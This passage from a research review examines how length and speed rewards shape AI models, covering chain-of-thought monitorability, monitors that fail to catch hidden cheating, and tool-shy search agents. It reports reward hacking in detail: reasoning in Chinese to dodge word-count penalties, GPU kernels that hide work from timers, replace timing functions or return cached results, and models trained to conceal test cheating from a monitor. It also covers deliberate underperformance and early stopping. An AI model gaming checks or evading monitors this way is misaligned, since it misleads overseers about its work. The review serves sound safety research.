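Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise two further studies that each tested how a single length penalty affects monitorability. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty that applied only above a set length. The shape of that penalty is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the ThinkPrune cut-off also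 acts only above a set length, and the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained with it lost little monitorability.

MacDermott and colleagues also saw models evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces would find very few in a long passage, which is presumably why the switch worked. This is a clear case of reward hacking. Penalizing tokens instead of words would close this loophole.

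A chain of thought in Chinese may still contain all the reasons a reader needs, but they are useful only to a reader who understands the language. Guan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that doesn't understand French, which can't monitor reasoning in French even if the reasoning is faithful. Most large language models read Chinese well, so an automatic monitor might lose nothing, but an engineer who reads only English couldn't check the reasoning.

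### Putting the reasons back

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first made a model's reasoning harder to monitor by training the model to shorten it, then tried to reverse the effect. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model far larger than any in the experiments above. A judge model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Their monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. After 200 steps of training with a length penalty on correct answers, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro.

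These declines are modest, and they measure something different from the hint tests. A chain of thought can give a complete, readable argument for an answer without mentioning the professor's opinion that prompted the answer.

The repair is a second round of training with a reward for reasoning that is informative about the output. For each prompt, the model produces a group of chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for one attempt is

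reward = (log P(output given its own reasoning) − log of the average P(output given each reasoning in the group)) / length of the output

where P is the probability that the model assigns to that output. If every chain of thought in the group makes the output equally likely, the reward is 0. It is positive when an attempt's own reasoning points to its output more strongly than the others do. Anwar and colleagues capped the reward at the top end, so that training would concentrate on the least informative attempts. They also penalised changes in which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Without this restraint, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code that a reader would not understand.

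Training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, which brought the score back to about 3.66, and kept 80% of the tokens that compression had saved. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42% and kept 82% of the savings. It recovered the least on AIME, 24%, and kept 73% of the savings. Accuracy on AIME and MMLU-Pro held steady or improved.

The reward has an obvious weakness for this purpose, because a chain of thought that only states the answer is highly informative about the output but contains no reasons. The rise in judged coverage suggests that the model did more than state the answer, but the method cannot directly encourage it to include reasons that influenced its decision but weren't needed to reach it.

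A second experiment shows that adding length is not enough to restore monitorability. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to cheat on programming tasks by passing the visible tests, and to hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. A control model rewarded simply for writing more reasoning wrote chains of thought of almost the same average length as the repaired model's, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

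## Rewards for speed

Speed and brevity are different. An agent can write a one-line command that starts an hour-long simulation, or have several copies of itself work in parallel and produce thousands of tokens within a minute. A length penalty therefore doesn't necessarily make a model fast. To encourage speed, developers penalize each step or second a task takes, reward code that runs quickly, or penalize agents for turns and tool calls.

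### When giving up pays

Many reinforcement learning environments deduct a little reward at every time step, so that the agent doesn't dawdle. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the agent reaches it with probability p after n steps, and each step costs c. Pursuing the goal then earns on average

10p − cn

If the agent can instead end the episode at once for a penalty of k, giving up earns more whenever

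p < (cn − k) / 10

With c = 0.1 and k = 1, a 20-step chase is worth starting only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. A 60-step chase has to succeed more than half the time, and a chase longer than 110 steps earns less than giving up even if it is certain to succeed.

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a computer game that went viral in China. In the game, a simulated wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a boulder and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the boulder. A failed chase of more than ten seconds lost it more points than the collision did.

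A wolf that was good at catching sheep would still score more by chasing them. If 20-second chases succeed 5% of the time, they earn 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 on average, which is worse than hitting the boulder, but if half of them succeed, they earn 5 − 2 = 3. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep when they trained it for longer. ChinAI is summarising a news article based on the designers' account, so the diagnosis depends on that account. If they are right, the wolf had no lasting preference for a quick end, and giving up was its best option only while it was bad at catching sheep. But an agent that always gives up gets no practice at the chase, so longer training helps only if it still tries other actions sometimes.

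Capping the time penalty can remove the incentive to give up. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a language model to plan chemical syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule. A completed plan earns 1 and a failed one earns −1, or −1.5 if the model never makes a valid tool call. The first 20 calls to a model that predicts single reaction steps carry no penalty. Each further call subtracts 0.02 from the reward, up to a total of 0.3, but only if the plan is completed. A similar penalty applies to plans with many reaction steps. Even the slowest and longest completed plan therefore earns 0.4, minus small deductions for any faulty tool calls.

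As with a length penalty, a model can still earn a higher average reward by rushing, even if it fails more often. A search of 35 calls that succeeds 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53, while a search of 20 calls that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60.

### Code that only looks fast

When a developer trains a model to write fast programs, speed is the task goal, not a side objective. The training goes wrong when the measured speed differs from the speed a user would get.

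In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The reward was a reference program's running time divided by that of the model's program. They used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks, whose timer measured only the processor's main stream, or queue of work. In their initial version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) moved work to extra streams that the timer did not measure. This produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times, although the computation was no faster. With countermeasures, the final system achieved an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

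The model also found tricks for which Li and colleagues give no counts:

- Some programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Users on GitHub spotted this one.
- Some reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing fewer inputs at a time.
- Some stored each result under the memory address of its input, and returned it again when a new input had the same address. The result was then wrong, but the check tolerated small errors and let a few cases through.

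Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the timing trick. They changed the timer to wait for every stream and checked that the output was in memory before the timer stopped. When the reward jumped, a second model inspected the code and compared it with the three most similar known exploits. They also re-timed suspiciously fast programs on another processor and limited how far any one reward could deviate from the average.

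The same tricks turn up without any training on the task. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), AI agents wrote and revised programs for 235 GPU problems, and the benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. These were the most common exploits:

| Exploit | Submissions | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less numerical precision | 259 | Tighter limits on error |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | Checking that those functions are unchanged |
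| Hiding work on extra streams | 100 | Banning extra streams |
| Returning stored results | 67 | New inputs at new memory addresses for every timed run |

Some of these are close to legitimate optimisation. The benchmark allows lower precision where the input and output formats match and the errors stay small, and its ban on extra streams also rules out some legitimate uses. As a further safeguard, it calculates the theoretical minimum running time for each problem on the hardware, and a program that appears to run faster than this needs inspection.

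The agents in *SOL-ExecBench* had instructions to make code faster and a score to improve, which may be enough to lead a capable model to exploit a loophole. Their exploits are therefore weak evidence of a trained preference for speed. They are better described as reward hacking, or specification gaming, the term Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use in *Specification gaming* (2020).

Training can reduce such behaviour once it is no longer rewarded. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write GPU kernels and found that some programs defined a kernel but never ran it. They added a check that marked a program as incorrect if none of its kernels ran. Without the check, an 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. With it, the share of exploits in a 14-billion-parameter model's programs fell from about 20% to about 3%. The drop suggests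 that the model was adapting to its grader, though it doesn't show how the model would behave under a weaker one.

Liu and colleagues also describe "lazy optimization", in which the model speeds up a trivial part of a program and leaves the slow part alone. In one case, the model's kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the processor's running time. Their reward helps to explain this. It was 0 for an incorrect program and, for a correct one,

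reward = 1 + speedup

with the speedup capped at 3. A trivial change that leaves the speed as it was earns 2, and a program that runs 1.2 times as fast earns 2.2. An ambitious rewrite with that speedup is worth attempting only if it works more than 2 / 2.2 ≈ 91% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then added the share of running time that the model's own kernels accounted for, and filtered out most training examples where this share was low. In a better program, where the share was 86%, the same rewrite would earn about 3.06, so it would be worth attempting if it worked more than about 65% of the time. Together, the two changes substantially raised the proportion of correct programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. But part of the laziness came from a lack of ability. The models struggled to write fast convolutions, a common operation in image processing for which expert-written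 code already exists, and worked on easier parts instead.

Larger models find similar shortcuts. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six, including running a kernel but ignoring its result, and writing an optimised branch that never executes. Even a real speedup on an isolated kernel may not carry over to the software that uses it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) notes that measurements on isolated kernels and in full software often correlate strongly but are not equivalent. It tests each kernel inside a complete AI framework and runs the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

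### Charging agents for searches

For an agent that looks things up, each search costs money and time. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, found that rewarding only correct answers often led models to search for things they already knew. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of tool calls, m. In one version,

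factor = cos(πm / (2m + c))

where the constant c controls how quickly it falls. If c is 2, the factor is 1 with no calls, 0.71 with one and 0.5 with two. Answering from memory then earns more than searching once if the remembered answer is right at least 71% as often.

Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. They also report "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. This score can rise even when a model searches too little and gets fewer answers right. A model that gets 80 answers right with 100 calls scores 0.8. If it drops to 60 right answers with 40 calls, its score rises to 1.5.

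*AdaTIR* (2026) disputes the claim that the method preserves accuracy. Its test of the method found consistent losses, including a 14.2% drop in exactly correct answers. The test isn't a strict replication, because the original code was not public and the test limited every model to one tool call. *AdaTIR* also proposes a competing method.

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) measures under-searching most directly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using text and image searches. Two of its runs used the same data and based 90% of the reward on the answer and 10% on the format, but one of them multiplied the answer's reward by 0.9 if the model used any tool. The table shows how often each model used at least one tool and how often it answered correctly.

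| Test set | Tool use with penalty | Tool use without | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 83.4% | 99.9% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| InfoSeek | 83.2% | 100% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| SimpleVQA | 63.4% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| LiveVQA | 88.4% | 100% | 29.1% | 32.3% |
| MMSearch | 91.2% | 100% | 48.2% | 58.5% |

The penalised model searched less and was less accurate on all five sets, although the tests did not penalise searching. *ProMMSearchAgent* calls this a "tool-shy" policy. This policy fits the definition of a side objective better than the wolf or the timing exploits do, because the tendency persisted without the reward that produced it.

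The penalised model seems to have learned to search less in general, instead of skipping a search only when that would raise its expected reward. The reward formula alone doesn't explain this. With a factor of 0.9, skipping a search raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 90% as likely to be right without it. On MMSearch, the original model answered only 7.2% of questions correctly without tools, so the gain in accuracy from searching usually far outweighed the penalty.

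But less searching may not explain all of the lost accuracy. MMSearch has 171 questions, and the penalised model got about 18 fewer right but skipped searching on only about 15 more. Another run gave a bonus for any tool call. That model used a tool on every MMSearch question and scored 46.8%, lower than the penalised model. Accuracy depends on how well a model searches as well as whether it does, and some of the difference may be chance.

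The experiment also provides little evidence about finishing too early. The penalty was the same for one call as for nine, so it did not discourage further searches after the first. The measure of tool use also ignores calls after the first.

Later designs try to penalise only searches that the model doesn't need. *SAAS* (2026) argues that a uniform penalty can discourage a model from gathering necessary evidence. It penalises any search on questions the model can answer from memory. On other questions, it penalises only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. A model that rarely searches gets little practice at searching well.

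Some developers now reward longer attempts instead. In *SearchArt* (2026), the reward rises with each turn until the attempt reaches a minimum length, to discourage attempts that "terminate too early", and then stays level over a middle range. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds 0.5% to the reward for an answer with each tool call, up to 15% after 30 calls. Wrong answers earn no bonus, but a model that would have been right after five calls still gains by making 25 more, and could learn to search too much. These designs show that developers consider premature stopping a risk, but not how often it happens.

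It is harder to set a suitable reward for elapsed time than for tool calls. MiniMax included relative completion time in the reward for its M2.5 model to encourage it to run parts of a task in parallel (*Forge*, 2026). Suppose an agent needs four searches of 30 seconds each. Running them together cuts the time from 120 seconds to 30, but so does running one and skipping the other three. The time reward is the same in both cases, so the rest of the reward has to distinguish them. A grader that checks only the final answer will miss skipped searches whenever the answer happens to be right. MiniMax does not explain whether a quick failure also earns the time reward, and does not report how often the model finishes prematurely.

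*Timely Machine* (2026) tells the model its time budget and trains it to stay within that budget, which makes speed part of the task goal. Its models completed more tasks on time after this reinforcement learning than before, but the effect on accuracy varied with the difficulty of the test. Because the budget is explicit, an evaluator can give the same model plenty of time and check whether it still stops early, which would show that it had learned more than to meet deadlines.

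## Testing finished models: the block-building experiments

In a training experiment, researchers choose the reward and so know which preference to look for, but anyone testing a finished commercial model can usually observe only its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic without using information about how the companies had trained them, to see whether each model did as well as its abilities allowed.

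### Scoring a model against its own abilities

Their score, which they call goal-directedness, places a model's actual result between two reference points:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with the model's own abilities − random)

Each term is an average over many attempts. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. The model could reach 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can, but it builds 16.5 cm. Its score is

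(16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities. A model can score 1 without solving the task perfectly. For example, if flawless measurement would give 18.5 cm but the model measures only well enough to reach 18 cm, it scores 1 by building 18 cm.

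The best possible result is the hardest term to estimate, because nobody can directly observe what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the model on each part of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record how far each estimate is from the truth. A simulation then takes the block heights from a real attempt, adds an error drawn from that record to each, picks the two blocks that now look tallest and adds up their true heights. The average over 10,000 simulations is the result to expect if the model measures as carefully during the full task as it does when it only has to measure.

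The method assumes that models try harder on a small task than on a large one. If a model took a single hasty measurement in both tasks, the simulation would treat the haste as a lack of ability, and the score would be close to 1. The score therefore detects a drop in effort between the small task and the large one, but could miss a preference for brevity that affects both equally.

### The four tasks

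The blocks exist only in text. The model writes one action per turn, such as measuring block a or stacking a on b, and a program returns the result. There are three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so about two thirds of the readings of an 8 cm block fall between 7.2 and 8.8 cm. The instructions mention this error and set no limit on the number of readings.

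| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, calculating tower heights, picking the best division |
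| Plan and Execute | Find the best division and build it, despite disruptions | The three abilities for Cognitive Effort, plus building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same without being given the heights | All five abilities |

In the tasks with disruptions, the program had a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to its reply.

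Three of the eight models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times per setting in March and April 2025. They excluded attempts that ran too long, usually past about 100 steps, which happened mostly with the smaller models. They also tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because they often made up the program's replies.

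### Less measuring in a larger task

All eight models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The choice of larger task made little difference. Most models then arranged the blocks less well than their measuring ability allowed, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. The two highest scorers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small to be sure of.

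On Plan and Execute, these two models built their towers about as well as they did when building was the only task. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether models become less impatient towards the end of a task. Another possible reason is that building is harder to skip, because the program rejected a claim to be finished if the model was still holding a block but never required a second reading. A model inclined to finish early would shorten its work most by skipping optional steps. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did not fit this pattern, since they were nearly perfect at building on its own but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute.

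The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues compared this order with a separate test of persistence, in which they asked each model to stack 15 blocks. The tower fell at a preset height, and the model was told that strong winds were the cause and that it could stop or start again. The models' willingness to rebuild matched their goal-directedness, except for the three Gemini models among the eight tested.

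A model that gives up in this test may lack persistence, but it may also be making a reasonable forecast that the next tower will fall, because the program's messages had described the wind as making building very difficult. In one published run, a preview version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, giving as its reason that the wind might make building impossible. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15.

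Everitt and colleagues tried encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash by adding "Really go for it" to its instructions for the two-block tower task. The model built better towers, especially when there were five blocks, but its results were still far below what its measuring ability predicted. Telling the model that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested ten motivational and demotivational messages on five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Messages that called the task futile or meaningless reliably made responses shorter and reduced effort and quality, as rated by another model. Encouraging messages, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. The discouraging messages are harder to interpret because they arguably change the task goal. A model that does less after its user calls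 the work pointless may be acting on the user's judgment.

### What a small cost per reading would do

A trained preference for finishing early could act like a small cost on each measurement. Averaging n readings of an 8 cm block leaves a typical error of

0.8 / √n cm

The error is 0.8 cm after one reading, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after sixteen. The second reading reduces it by 0.23 cm, the fifth by 0.04 cm and the seventeenth by less than 0.01 cm. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model treats each reading as costing as much as 0.05 cm of error. It then does best by minimising

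0.8 / √n + 0.05 × n

which is lowest at n = 4, so the model stops after four readings.

The same penalty per reading can lead to even less measuring in a larger task, where an extra reading is worth less. Suppose the model must choose between blocks of 8 and 8.5 cm for the last place in a two-block tower. Choosing the wrong one makes the tower only 0.5 cm shorter. With one reading of each block, the model chooses wrongly about 33% of the time, for an average loss of 0.17 cm. With four readings of each, it chooses wrongly about 20% of the time, for an average loss of 0.10 cm. The six extra readings gain 0.07 cm, or about 0.01 cm each, far less than the penalty of 0.05 cm per reading.

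A model with this fixed penalty would take four readings when asked for a height and might take only one when asked for a tower. A small side objective could therefore explain why every model measured less in the larger tasks. But the calculation would be the same whether the penalty came from fine-tuning or from the model's guess that the user is in a hurry.

### Rival explanations

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) work out when an agent should stop checking. In their simplest problem, one of several boxes contains a prize, and each check multiplies the final reward by γ. The best policy is to choose a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ. If γ is 0.9, the agent should stop when it is more than 90% sure. If checks don't reduce the reward, γ is 1 and the agent should continue until it is certain.

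One of the block-building runs shows that taking fewer readings can be sensible if they focus on the blocks that matter most. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It built the best possible tower with an average of 2.5 readings per block. Everitt and colleagues reply that fewer measurements would have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not.

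The instructions also set no penalty for measuring, so a model that stops while still in doubt is economizing in a way the user didn't request. It might still assume that the user values time, since "no limit" doesn't mean that measuring has no downside. Telling the model that extra turns carry no penalty would test this explanation.

Poor planning could distort the score, which assumes that a model can work out how to combine the parts of a task. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always identified the right approach, although on the three tasks with two towers they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should probably take more measurements also shows that it had identified the better procedure.

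Models do make planning mistakes, however. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated three blocks at about 6, 8 and 6 cm and decided to go ahead without measuring further. Based on those estimates, it should have stacked the two 6 cm blocks and left the 8 cm block alone, making the lower tower about 8 cm high. It instead put the 8 cm block on one of the 6 cm blocks, leaving a lower tower of 5.8 cm. The estimates were good enough, so the mistake was in the planning, even though it looks like impatience.

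In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the model's faulty internal map could explain 88% of its wrong moves in mazes with few walls, falling to 37% in the densest ones. Testing the parts of a task separately might not reveal such errors, because they may appear only when the model has to keep track of the whole task.

A model's stated intention is also limited evidence of what it can do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares a reasoning model's stated intention to explore with the experiments it then proposes. On two of three measures of exploration, the correlation between the two was indistinguishable from zero. It became positive on all three when the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. The model may have meant to explore without knowing which experiments would do that. This explanation fits Gemini 1.5 Pro less well,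 because taking a second reading of a block is much simpler.

Models often perform worse as the text in front of them gets longer, and a larger task produces more text. Everitt and colleagues tested this by giving the Gemini models the parts of a task one after another in a single conversation. The model estimated the height of each block in turn and only then received the instruction to build. The conversation was at least as long as in the ordinary task, but the results were generally better, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash in some settings. Long context is therefore unlikely to be the main cause for the Gemini models, but the test didn't include the others.

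A model may take a certain number of readings out of habit, without weighing their value. In a published run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after five readings between 4.85 and 5.20 cm. Gemini 2.0 Flash, after being told that nothing mattered, also stopped at five, although its readings ranged from 4.04 to 6.46 cm. In another run, it planned three readings before taking any. A model that was weighing costs and benefits would normally take more readings when they varied more.

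These are only a few runs, but they suggest a simple test of varying the noise to see whether the number of readings changes. The test would show how the model decides when to stop, but not where the tendency came from, because even a fixed habit could come from training that favoured brevity.

### When a low score reflects another goal

The score measures only the goal in the prompt, so a model could pursue a mixture of goals very effectively and still get a low score. In the example with a score of 0.5, suppose that reaching 18 cm instead of 16.5 cm takes 30 more actions. If the model treats each action as equivalent to losing 0.06 cm of height, the extra actions count as a loss of 1.8 cm, which is more than the 1.5 cm gained. Stopping at 16.5 cm is then the best choice for its mixture of goals.

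A preference that does little harm to the task may also not show up in the score. Arghal and colleagues gave their model mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. It made optimal moves 76.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% in the same mazes without a key. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without a key, but with about 100 attempts in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

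*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers an earlier measure that applies to any goal researchers can write down. It is based on how well they can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues that goal. In principle, researchers could use it to compare "build the best tower" with "build a good tower in few steps" on the same set of runs. The paper's experiments were small and did not involve block building.

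Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. For example, a tennis player's goal could be described as winning the match or as winning it in under a certain number of minutes. Speed as a side objective raises the same difficulty, since a model that quickly builds a slightly uneven pair of towers may have failed at one goal or succeeded at another. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could solve some problems with earlier measures. Their criticism is also weaker when the instructions ask for the highest possible tower and allow unlimited measurements, because the user has said a good deal about what counts as success.

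A more practical criticism comes from *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of the block-building study. One commenter points out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score above 95%, and even GPT-4 scores above 70%, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models. The method also works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts and whose results researchers can predict from those parts. The commenter still thinks it could help detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. An unexpectedly low score would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show whether the model was sandbagging or preferred to finish early.

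Other researchers have suggested that training causes low effort. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes agents' poor exploration to being optimised to complete tasks with few interactions. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that penalties on long answers probably biased models towards brevity. Like the conjecture by Everitt and colleagues, these are explanations of how finished models behave. Testing them would require comparing models trained with and without the suspected pressure.

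### Larger tasks and noisy measurements in newer models

Newer models also put less work into a task when it is part of something larger. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several into one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy on difficult science questions in groups of ten. In more ordinary conditions, with random groups of six from the whole question set, the same model lost 0.9 points and used 18% fewer output tokens.

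Li and colleagues measured how much open-weight models reasoned about each question when a prompt contained several. With k questions, the median amount across models and datasets was roughly k^(−0.54) times the amount used for a single question, or about 29% for ten questions. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the models were not running out of room. It would have been more sensible to cut more where there was reasoning to spare, but the models cut by about the same proportion on every question, which did the most damage on questions that needed long reasoning.

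The cause of this reduction is unknown. Li and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo 3 7B, taken after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reasoning shrank at similar rates in all three, although the final version lost less accuracy. The tendency was present before the last round of reinforcement learning, so a length penalty in that round can't have created it. The example answers might have taught it, but the comparison doesn't test this.

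Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, argue that an ideal model would use about as much reasoning to answer two unrelated questions together as it would use in total to answer them separately. Most of the models they tested did not, and fine-tuning models to come closer to this standard generally improved their accuracy. But less reasoning isn't always worse. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used 817 tokens on a two-step problem and 1,197 on just one of its steps, yet it was right more often on the whole problem (50% against 38%).

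*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) is closest to the measurement part of the block-building tasks. In it, models search for the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants, using 60 noisy measurements in 15 rounds of four. Each measurement can test a new variant or repeat an earlier one. The table shows the share of measurements that were repeats and the true value of the variant each model chose at the end, on an artificial landscape where the best variant has a value of 8.76. The scripted rule repeats its current best variant once per round and otherwise tries similar ones.

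| Model or rule | Measurements spent on repeats | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 repeated measurements far too often, even when Karim and Keon made repeats useless by removing the noise. Giving them a list of promising untested variants sharply reduced the repeats, so these models seem to have lacked ideas about what to try next. Taking many measurements is not a reliable sign of effort towards the goal.

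Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and resembles the older Gemini model that measured each block once. In 78% of its runs on this landscape, it had measured its final choice only once, although it sometimes reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens before a single round. A desire to finish early can't explain this, because the budget was fixed at 60 measurements and relying on single readings didn't let it finish sooner. That makes the same explanation less certain for the block-building models. A habit of trusting the first reading would fit both cases.

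None of these later studies repeats the block-building tasks on current models. A repeat would need harder tasks, because the best models of early 2025 already scored close to 1. It would also need to vary the stated cost of a measurement and the amount of noise, to distinguish a preference for finishing early from habit or a sensible decision to stop.

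## What has been seen in deployed systems

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, explains why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had seemed to get worse over the previous weeks. It traces users' complaints to three changes, each meant to save time or tokens. One was a setting, one an instruction and one a software change with a bug in it, and none involved fine-tuning.

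| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions (with a bug) | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on the length of text | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Length limits in Claude Code

The length limits were a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before the user's messages. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and it limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic wrote it while preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write more than its predecessor. The extra text made the model better at hard problems but used more output tokens.

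Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic's engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, one line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it four days after introducing it.

This comparison has an advantage over many training experiments as evidence that brevity can make a model's work worse. The model was the same with and without the line, so the difference came from the instruction and not from some other effect of further training. But the comparison can't show that fine-tuning gives a model a lasting preference for brevity, which takes experiments that vary the training itself. The model also wasn't acting on a side objective, because the designer had asked for short text.

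It is unclear which half of the line reduced coding quality. The exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to final responses, so an agent in the middle of a difficult repair still had at most 25 words to say what it had found. If models use this text partly to work out their next step, the limit could have harmed the work as well as the explanation. Anthropic does not discuss this possibility. It says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might have done less harm in a different prompt.

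Outsiders can't check the size of the effect either. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its number of tasks or say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points. Across many evaluations, a few scores can be expected to drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because two models dropped by the same amount.

The first round of tests may have missed the problem because it was too narrow, too small or both. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent completes 80% of the tasks in a suite of 500. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is

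√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.025

so a drop of three points is only about 1.2 standard errors and looks like noise. The suite would need about 1,400 tasks for the same drop to reach two standard errors, though comparing the runs task by task would reduce that number. Extra tasks help only if some of them need the text that the limit removes. The MATS researchers had the same difficulty when their compressed model did well on competition maths and dropped methods from code.

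The change to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, was a different kind of mistake. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic knew about the lower intelligence but misjudged whether users would accept it. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and in April it raised the default again.

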